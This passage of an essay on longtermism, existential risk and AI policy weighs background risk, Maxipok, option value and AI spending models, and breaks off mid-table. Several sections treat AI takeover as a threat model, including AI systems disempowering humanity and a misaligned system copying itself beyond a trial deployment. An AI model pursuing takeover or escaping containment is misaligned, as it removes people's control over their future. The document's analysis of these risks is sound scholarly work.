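Harm A might be a deep economic crisis after AI agents disrupt the world's payment systems. Harm B might be a slight but lasting loss of people's influence over their governments. The losses below are measured in years' worth of value.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost each year | 10% | 1% |
| Recovery rate per year | 10% | 0.01% |
| Cost with no background risk | 1 | 100 |
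| Cost with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.99 | 9.1 |
| Cost with a background risk of 10% a year | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The risk of civilisation ending for other reasons hardly affects how much harm the crisis does, unless that risk is very high, because people usually recover within a decade or so. The loss of influence would last 10,000 years on average in a civilisation safe from other dangers, but only about ten years in one with a 10 per cent chance each year of ending. In the second case the crisis is worse, even though the loss of influence is still much harder to undo.

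Harm A becomes the greater loss once background risk exceeds about 1.1 per cent a year, but few people think the risk is that high, since it would give civilisation a two-in-three chance of ending within a century. Ord's estimate of total risk, one in six per century, would be about 0.18 per cent a year if it never changed. At that rate, the loss from harm B would still be about five times as large as the loss from harm A, though only a twentieth as large as it would be in a perfectly safe world. At realistic levels, background risk is more likely to shrink the advantage of preventing permanent losses than to eliminate it.

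### Tarsney's model

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney uses similar reasoning to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on existential risks would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise that chance by one percentage point. $1 million would buy a tiny share of that effort, enough to raise the chance by two in a hundred trillion.

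The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved, or, if humanity had died out, a new intelligent species could have appeared and built its own civilisation. After either event, humanity's survival through those first thousand years makes no further difference. Tarsney's rate of cancelling events therefore combines background risk and recovery, like *h* + *r* in the formula.

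If humanity stays on Earth and continues to produce about 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the research adds an expected 0.00012 years of healthy life annually. At that rate, it would take about 83 million years to match the health programmes, so the research is the better choice only if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 83 million years. If people instead settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the amount that could be lost grows over time, and the research is better if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years.

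Tarsney chose most of these numbers to be unfavourable to the research. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and future civilisation produced a hundred times as much value as today's, the research would be the better option even for a civilisation that stayed near the Sun and faced a cancelling event about every 170 years.

Uncertainty strengthens the case for the research even more. Suppose there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events would then happen only once in a million years. Those two small chances alone would make the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes.

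Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. By the same reasoning, someone might have to give their savings to a stranger who promised them a trillion happy lifetimes, however unlikely the promise was. A high forecast of AI risk does not remove this worry for a single donor, because one donor's money still has only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe. The worry is much weaker for a government or a leading AI company. If a law would reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, supporting it does not require betting on a minuscule probability.

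### Thorstad's objections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that every happy future life adds value, but thinks longtermists have greatly overestimated how much value we can save.

Bostrom's disputed calculation assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives 10 million billion future lives of a century each. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. But that reduction applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. Humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20 per cent that many longtermists estimate for this century.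 People today might be able to lower the risk for themselves and their grandchildren, but they cannot make thousands of later generations equally careful.

Thorstad's second objection is that the value of preventing one catastrophe depends on how likely the others are. *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows this with a model in which every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous. In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, however high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, a humanity that survives this century can expect five centuries' worth of value, including this one, and halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points. If the risk is 2 per cent, humanity can expect fifty centuries' worth if it survives this one, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point.

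Reducing existential risk by a fixed amount is worth less in a more dangerous world. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds half a century to humanity's expected future if the risk is otherwise 0.2 per cent a century, but only half a year if it is 20 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity will always be in great danger therefore has less reason to protect its distant future.

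The assumed level of total existential risk can change which projects are worth funding. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risk by 1 per cent might save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents. Thorstad recalculates this with a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, and counts only the reduction in biological risk this century. The lowest cost per year of life saved is then $250, compared with about $100 for the best health charities. If the total risk is only 1 per cent a century, the programme can still be cheaper than the charities.

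Finally, Thorstad argues that there may be far fewer future people than longtermists assume. MacAskill has described a future in which ten billion people are alive at any one time for 500 million years, or about 50 million billion people in all. Thorstad cites projections by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Settling space may also help less than Tarsney assumes. If each new colony takes a thousand years to grow before it sends settlers to the next star, cancelling events would have to be about nine times rarer for the research to be the better choice.

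The population objection is the least secure of the three, because it depends on people continuing to have small families for centuries. Thorstad acknowledges this uncertainty but points out that the population could recover and still stay far below what the Earth can support. The objection about background risk is much harder to answer, because it applies to any permanent loss, including tyranny and disempowerment. A longtermist who thinks this century is dangerous needs a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer.

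### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. People have recently acquired the means to destroy themselves, but if they learn to control those means, the risk could fall and stay low. Surviving this century could then give humanity a very long and safe future.

*High risk, low reward* calculates what this reply requires. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period, and somebody reduces this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. The table gives the value of that reduction, measured in centuries.

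| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk now is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, the person should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

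Thorstad considers three reasons why the risk might fall and finds none sufficient. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make it thousands of times safer. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as they often do on clean air, but the main dangers come from new technology, which also keeps advancing. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth could probably reach Mars.

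Thorstad leaves aside a fourth reason, that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it is unclear whether very advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction from other causes.

There is reason, however, to expect low background risk under an AI-enabled tyranny. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill suggests that advanced AI could help a society predict and manage almost any environmental disaster. A government that used AI to prevent rebellions could also use it to prevent pandemics, so the recovery rate and the background risk would both fall, giving the regime more time to do harm. If both were 0.001 per cent a year, a regime that halved the value of every year would destroy 25,000 years' worth of value.

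The reply works even if it is uncertain that the danger will pass. A 10 per cent chance that, after two centuries, the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent per century would by itself make the reduction in the table worth about 16 centuries. That probability is far higher than the tiny ones that worried Tarsney, but even 10 per cent is hard to justify.

### If another civilisation takes humanity's place

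Extinction seems to be the clearest example of a permanent loss. Believing that some civilisation is better than none is apparently enough reason to think extinction bad for the long-run future. In a 2025 essay, MacAskill challenges this by asking what would happen after humanity died out.

MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually develop the intelligence to build a civilisation. If no species did, he sees about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is 25 per cent. If the replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 per cent less than if humanity could not be replaced.

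These percentages are little more than guesses. Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent life arises differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Evolution might take many millions of years to produce a replacement, and the value of those years would still be lost. But because a replacement might arise, preventing extinction is clearly good for the long-run future only if human civilisation would not be much worse than whatever replaced it.

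MacAskill expects that AI systems which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Judging a takeover by its effects on the distant future therefore requires comparing that civilisation with the one humans would have built. Someone who thinks it hopeless to predict which would be better cannot object to a takeover on the grounds of those effects, though they could still object to the deaths of 8 billion people.

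The long-run loss from an AI takeover depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. If it were 60 per cent as good as the human civilisation it replaced, the takeover would destroy 40 per cent of the future's value, which is less than either of Greaves's suggested thresholds for an existential catastrophe. If value requires conscious experience and the machines, like those Bostrom describes, had none, nearly all of the future's value would be lost.

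An unfeeling AI civilisation that replaced humanity could be a greater long-run loss than a virus that killed every human. Another species might evolve to take humanity's place after the virus, but machines that already occupied the Earth might prevent this.

### Whose lives count

The argument from the size of the future also depends on population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

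**Total views** add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On these views, each additional happy life makes the world better, so even painless extinction would destroy an enormous amount of value. They also imply that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and rejected total views because of it.

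On views that count only people who will exist anyway, nothing is lost when happy people never come to exist. These views reverse Parfit's comparison of the two wars, because the larger war adds only 80 million deaths to the smaller war's toll. Extinction caused by AI would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but the length of the future it cut off would not make it any worse.

Permanent tyranny would have living victims in every generation, but these views may still give little weight to its effects on later ones. A world dictatorship would change who was born, and after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. If these people's lives were still worth living, the dictatorship would not have made any of them worse off. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He was sure there must be some objection to choices that make life worse for later generations,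 but could not find the principle that would explain it.

A looser version of the view avoids this result by comparing how well people's lives go, even if different people would exist in each outcome. On this version, a permanent tyranny would be an enormous loss, but the absence of future people after extinction would still not be a loss. Someone who accepts it has a strong reason to worry about AI-enabled dictatorship even if they reject most longtermist arguments about extinction.

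**Views that give priority to suffering** can rank the outcomes differently again. If the future would contain a great deal of suffering, extinction might prevent more harm than it caused. The worst outcome would be a lasting regime or AI civilisation that made huge numbers of beings suffer.

Parfit objected to one theory of this kind, which limits how much value happiness can add in any period but not how bad suffering can be. Suppose one person in ten billion suffers terribly throughout life and nearly everyone else flourishes. If enough of these people lived in the same century, the theory would imply that it would be better if none of them existed. If the same people lived ten billion at a time over many centuries, it would imply that their existence was very good. Parfit thought it absurd that the dates alone could make so much difference. This is a good objection to that theory, but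 not to every view that gives suffering extra weight.

Theories are harder to apply when they make the value of an extra life depend on how many others there are or how well they live. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines such theories but does not settle how they should evaluate existential risk.

Someone unsure which view is right could weight each by how likely they think it is. Tarsney points out that total views might then dominate the decision even if that person thought them very probably false, because so much more value is at stake under those views. Philosophers disagree about whether to handle moral uncertainty this way. A person who refuses to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous reward could reasonably also refuse to base their decisions on a moral theory they almost entirely reject.

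## Is existential catastrophe the only permanent change worth preventing?

A permanent 1 per cent drop in the value of every year causes the same expected loss as a one-in-a-hundred chance of immediate extinction, even though it is not an existential catastrophe. Many people who prioritise the far future still work only on existential catastrophes.

They often follow Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom's reason concerns which futures are likely. He wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if "likely scenarios fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He also thought that many civilisations, once good enough, might come ever closer to the best possible path. A 1 per cent flaw would then disappear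 by itself, and only the category the future ended up in would matter.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) accept that the far future matters enormously but reject the rule. It rests on an assumption they call "Dichotomy", which holds that the value of the future will almost certainly fall into one of two clusters and that nothing people do can move it into the gap between them.

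### Splitting an action's effect in two

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action with a baseline in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money:

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if it does. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. Catastrophe counts as zero, so the expected value in each case is *P* × *K*. Multiplying out the formula gives *P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀, the change in expected value due to the action.

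The first product is the action's "existential impact", the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. The second is its "trajectory impact", the value it adds by improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows Maxipok considers only existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi use a hypothetical case about bioweapons to show how focusing only on existential risk can go wrong. In this case, small terrorist groups have become able to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

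If the future without a world government is worth 1, then *P*₀ is 0.99, *K*₀ is 1, *P*₁ is 1 and *K*₁ is 0.95:

- **Existential impact:** (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01
- **Trajectory impact:** 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- **Total:** −0.04

Followers of Maxipok would form the government, because the future would keep 95 per cent of its value and so still count as OK. Doing so would make the future 4 per cent worse on average.

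The result depends heavily on whether the damage is permanent. If people could reform the government after a thousand years, the damage would be only 0.005 per cent of the value of a million-year future, and forming the government would clearly be right. The two options are equally good if the damage has a one-in-five chance of being permanent and is otherwise soon repaired. The calculation also gives present people no special weight. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, and someone who cares mainly about them could reasonably choose the government anyway.

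### Would surviving societies converge?

The case would no longer be persuasive if futures fell into two clusters, because a surviving society would not stay 5 per cent worse. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect such clustering.

One argument for Maxipok is Bostrom's idea of convergence. A society might be drawn towards the best future once it was good enough, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If so, a civilisation that could achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 per cent. Convergence on a mediocre future would also support Maxipok, as long as every surviving society ended up in much the same place.

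To answer this question, MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator could discover what is morally best and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The future could then be almost anything from terrible to wonderful, depending on what the dictator wanted.

A more careful argument for convergence is that the benefit of spending on oneself shrinks as one gets richer, while the benefit of spending on a moral cause may hardly shrink at all. Suppose someone gets ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* million dollars on themselves, and 0.01 units from each million given to a cause. They stop spending on themselves at $100 million, where the next million brings the same satisfaction either way. They would therefore give away 99 per cent of a $10 billion fortune, even though they care only slightly about the cause.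 If future people are vastly richer than we are, most resources could go to moral ends.

But those ends might be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi imagine people building endless temples to their favourite god. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, might also persist as people get richer. One person's desire to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but if many people share it, their rivalry can consume any amount of resources.

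People who sincerely want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would plausibly come to agree as they shared evidence and arguments. This does not apply to people who care about one particular thing. Someone devoted to a religion's glory and someone devoted to animal welfare might never agree, however long they talked.

### Does value have a ceiling?

The second defence is that a nearly perfect future may be easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy and free people, with little suffering, no war and a restored natural world. By common sense, this society is close to the best possible. Few people would give it up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. If value has a ceiling near this level, most societies that survive might come close to it.

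However, the ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving societies to reach but far enough above the present world that there is much to gain from a long future. If one ceiling applied to the total value of everything in the universe, the importance of acting today would also depend on how well ancient peoples or distant aliens had lived, which seems absurd.

A more damaging problem is that, even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there seems to be no similar limit to how bad it can be. If a huge population lived in agony, ten times as many people in the same agony would seem about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making the worst ones less bad could be extremely valuable even if it prevented no catastrophe.

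If value has a low ceiling and no floor, human survival could even be undesirable. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system nearly reached the ceiling, a civilisation that filled every system with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy one was good. Even a minuscule chance of that outcome would then make extinction look better than survival, so someone who accepts this view has no reason to follow Maxipok.

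### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

According to the third defence, a few ways of using matter and energy might produce at least a thousand times as much value as the others. For instance, if happiness were all that mattered, the best use might be a computer designed to have the most pleasant experiences possible. Nearly all other futures would be worth almost nothing compared with one devoted to the best use.

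This argument should be judged against *likely* uses of resources, since most *possible* uses are irrelevant. Nearly every way of arranging metal and plastic fails to make a working car, but car factories still make cars because the people in them are trying to. Future people trying to live well could similarly do much better than chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether the very best human experiences are far more intense than the rest. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which gives the idea some support. Research on the senses is evidence against it, because perceived brightness or loudness rises much more slowly than the physical signal.

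MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of one's life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Preferring the first implies that the best possible experience is at most about 1,200 times as good as the best one has known. But people may be unable to imagine anything better, and human brains did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this defence, which seems right given how little anyone knows about minds unlike our own.

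### A future with several owners

Even if the third defence were correct, the future's value could fall between the two clusters if different groups controlled different parts of it. Suppose one group makes the best use of its resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. If that group controls 30 per cent of all resources, the future is worth 30 per cent of the best possible one. Raising its share to 31 per cent adds as much value as reducing extinction risk by about 3.3 percentage points, because preventing extinction would preserve a future worth only 30 per cent of the best possible one.

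Resources can be split between good causes and pointless ones across different groups, within a group, or in one person's budget. In space, a split between groups might last because star systems would be hard to conquer.

This argument is strongest if there are only a few groups. With millions of independent groups, good and bad choices might largely average out, and nobody could do much to change the total. The main task would then be to survive until the division took place, much as Maxipok implies.

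MacAskill and Assadi also argue that we should be uncertain whether outcomes fall into two clusters or are widely spread. If we give each some chance, our overall forecast is spread out too. In the world-government case, even someone 70 per cent confident that society would recover from the 5 per cent loss should expect to lose 1.5 per cent of the future's value, more than the 1 per cent gained by preventing extinction.

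A defender of Maxipok could answer that the theories on which there are two clusters also make the best futures far more valuable, so those theories should get more weight. But philosophers have no agreed way to compare value between moral theories. Giving more weight to whichever theory has the highest stakes also has no natural stopping point. A theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest would lose out to one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and that theory would lose out to one on which it is ten billion times better.

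### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that a single case cannot refute a rule of thumb. Bostrom himself described Maxipok as a rule of thumb at best. It should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people could realistically follow.

MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter version of Maxipok. They take it to mean that, in the decisions that matter most for the long run, any action with nearly the best overall effect must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. The commenter defends a weaker assumption, that among changes that could be locked in and would predictably make the future worse, *most* would leave less than 10 per cent of its value. If so, most of these changes would be existential catastrophes, and someone using Maxipok would seldom overlook anything important.

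Nobody knows whether the weaker assumption is true. If it is, Maxipok is a good way to choose between research projects, most of which have little effect on who holds power. But it is poorly suited to judging proposals that reduce risk by concentrating power, because it doesn't account for the harm of concentrating power.

MacAskill and Assadi instead suggest working on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Possible examples are the legal rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the design of the first global government. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, adds that this argument does not make reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. The new category is wider but harder to use, because well-informed people who agree on what extinction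 is might still disagree about whether a particular law on digital minds would make the future better or worse.

*Beyond Maxipok* suggests a way to avoid some of that disagreement. It treats preventing existential catastrophe as necessary but not sufficient, and proposes that people also prepare for a good process of collective reflection about what to do with the future. Because nobody yet understands what such a process requires, it advises against committing to any particular version.

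### What people can agree on

Preventing extinction also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia could all agree to avoid extinction, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. If one country tried to improve the long-run future, the others might see this as an attempt to control it.

US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, avoiding a 0.1 per cent chance of everyone in the country dying would be worth more than $3 trillion to Americans alone. The agencies' figure is meant for small risks, such as those from traffic or pollution, so it is a poor guide to what people would pay. Still, the calculation shows that one can justify spending a great deal on preventing extinction without appealing to future generations.

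Broad support for a cause can also be a reason to work on something else. If governments eventually spend heavily on preventing pandemics, an extra donation to that cause will achieve little, while few people may be working on the rights of digital minds. Some ways of improving the long-run future also do not require agreement about values. Governments could make major AI treaties expire unless renewed, postpone claims to resources in space, or prevent any one country or company from controlling the most powerful systems.

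### Severity and permanence in AI policy

MacAskill and Assadi argue that if only extinction had lasting effects, as a defender of Maxipok might claim, this would support a different rule, which is to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. Preventing an AI takeover would then lose its priority, because the AI systems would probably carry on a civilisation without us. In an online comment, MacAskill accordingly describes AI safety as a question of who guides the future.

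A civilisation built by AI systems after a takeover could have any degree of value, so dividing outcomes into OK and not OK is misleading. If it were 60 per cent as good as ours, someone applying Maxipok with either of Greaves's thresholds would have to call the takeover an OK outcome, even though it would reduce the future's expected value as much as a 40 per cent chance of extinction would.

Severity and permanence therefore need separate estimates. Each of the hypothetical measures below reduces the probability of one harm, assuming a future that lasts a million years and is worth one unit of value a year.

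| Harm | Reduction in its probability | Value lost each year | Duration | Expected value saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.1 percentage points | 100% | The whole future | 1,000 units |
| Developers fix a mistaken moral view in AI systems for good | 10 percentage points | 2% | The whole future | 2,000 units |
| A government uses AI to impose a brutal dictatorship | 10 percentage points | 80% | 50 years | 4 units |

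The mistaken moral view is the mildest of the three harms in any given year, but preventing it saves the most value. Preventing extinction would save more if people corrected the mistake before half of the future had passed. The dictatorship ranks last only because it is temporary. Its victims would suffer far more than anyone living with the mistaken view, and a government that cared mainly about people alive now would rank it much higher.

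Measures against AI risk can also resemble the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's case. If one international agency controlled all the most capable AI systems, it might prevent terrorists from using them to make a virus, but it could also become impossible to remove. Suppose the benefits and costs are the same as in the original case. If the agency's powers expired after fifty years, the cost would fall from 50,000 units to 2.5, while the benefit would stay at 10,000. But creating the agency would still be a mistake if there were more than about a one-in-five chance that it would use its AI systems to stay in power permanently.

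## Does irreversibility justify caution even if the far future counts for little?

Someone who gives little weight to people living a thousand years from now can still have a reason to be especially careful with irreversible choices. People can't undo such a choice if they later learn it was a mistake, so postponing it lets them use what they learn in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

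The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this argument in 1974, in a paper on preserving the natural environment. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company log an ancient forest. If it preserves the forest, it can still allow logging next year, but if the company cuts down the trees and people later come to value wilderness more, nobody alive will see the forest return. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, which comes from keeping the choice open until people know more. In the same year, the economist Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain payoff with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, because the average leaves out the benefit of being able to respond to new information.

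The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the idea into debates about regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that when a harm might be irreversible, governments should be willing to pay something to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. He also wanted governments to give serious weight to catastrophic outcomes even when these are unlikely, but warned that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses.

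A small example shows how much irreversibility can matter. A new technology has a 90 per cent chance of yielding 10 units of value in each of two periods, and a 10 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm in each. Everyone learns which at the end of the first period. Before then, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units per period.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
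| Deploy now, and withdraw it if it is harmful | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then deploy it only if it is beneficial | 0 | 9 | 9 |

People should deploy the technology at once if they can withdraw it, but should wait if they cannot, even though deploying it would do more good than harm on average.

With these payoffs, irreversibility changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between about 9 and 17 per cent. In that range, people should deploy the technology at once only if they can withdraw it. Below the range they should deploy it at once, and above it they should wait, whether or not they can withdraw it.

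The example depends on how much people value the near future, not the far future. If they value the second period at less than 80 per cent of the first, deploying now is better than waiting, even if deployment is irreversible. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, that happens if the answer takes more than about seven and a half years. Option value is therefore a good reason to wait only if the answer is coming soon.

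### If waiting teaches nothing

The example also assumes that people learn the truth whether or not they deploy the technology. If they can learn it only by deploying, people who wait will face the same gamble in the second period, and deploying then is worth 4 units. Deploying at once is worth 8 units even if nobody can withdraw the technology, so it becomes the better choice.

In his TIME essay of October 2026, Irving argues that we cannot expect the most fundamental debates about AI to be resolved until it is too late to change course. If he is right, a government that waits for experts to agree will act too late. But his argument also weakens the option-value case for a pause, since a pause that doesn't resolve these debates only postpones the risk.

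Irving still thinks the time to pause AI development is now, and his view does not depend on option value. At his roughly even odds of disaster, the technology in the example would have an expected value of −20 units per period, so people should not deploy it without better evidence, however long that takes. A pause could also make AI safer without resolving the debates about it. If safety work during the first period cut the chance of harm from 10 per cent to below about 3 per cent, waiting would be better than irreversible deployment even if nobody learned anything else.

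Gradual deployment is another way to learn. Suppose people try the technology in a tenth of the economy, and the trial reveals whether it is harmful. The trial is worth 0.4 units on average in the first period. In the second, people extend the technology to the whole economy if it is beneficial, which adds 9 units on average. The possibility that it is harmful and they remain stuck with it in that tenth subtracts 0.5 units on average. The total is 8.9 units, almost as much as if they could learn whether the technology is harmful without deploying it.

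Gradual deployment works only if a small trial does proportionately little harm. A misaligned system that can copy itself might not stay in the tenth of the economy where people first used it. Some harms also appear only at scale. An insurance company that hands its decisions to AI can hire experienced staff from its competitors if the system fails, but not if all of them have handed their decisions to AI too. Gradual deployment could then gradually disempower people unless they keep the ability to stop at every step.

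### How quickly should a risky technology spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a similar choice across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

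People gradually become more confident as time passes without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once

extra output per year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the chance per year that it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, so an adopting sector initially has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of being caught in a disaster. After twenty years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent.

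If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason to delay in this model, as in the two-period example.

A faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. When the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the best path takes about 40 years to adopt the new one in every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the best path takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage if people cannot get rid of it. Faster growth also means more of the benefits come in later years, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

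This result depends on the far future more than it first appears to. At Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the total is 500 times, but more than four-fifths of that comes from damage more than a century away. Over the first hundred years alone, the totals are about 54 and 91 times. If only those years count, the case for gradual adoption still holds, but the case for adopting faster-improving technologies more slowly is much weaker. That second case also applies only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

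Companies will tend to adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax on using AI could correct this if it were higher in sectors where the damage to others would be greater or harder to reverse. If governments cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

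Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the risk at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might increase the risk, or might teach people how to use the technology safely, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. The best speed of adoption therefore depends on how much people could learn from research and contained tests before they deploy a system widely.

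### What the lives of people now alive can justify

A more direct argument for caution is that an AI catastrophe could kill people alive now. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much preventing this would be worth if future generations counted for nothing. At the usual US figure of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

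How much of this a country should spend depends on what the money would achieve. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years.

| Change to the main case | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
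|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the United States, 1 per cent of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) Stanford interview with Jones.

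In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation, since nobody has measured how much safety a given sum would buy, so Jones assumes a wide range. The results are good evidence that a 1 per cent risk would justify large spending on measures that work, but they cannot show that such measures exist.

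In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider it a better guide for democracies than longtermism, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

These arguments support preventing mass death, whether or not the loss is permanent. For a person with forty years to live, a dictatorship that lasts sixty years is as bad as one that lasts forever. Jones's calculation would not count permanent disempowerment without deaths. Anyone who cares only about present people therefore has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but little reason to consider a permanent harm worse than one that lasts for the rest of those people's lives.

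In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. In the model, AI either raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year or makes people infinitely rich immediately. It may also cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. The answer depends heavily on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

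| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
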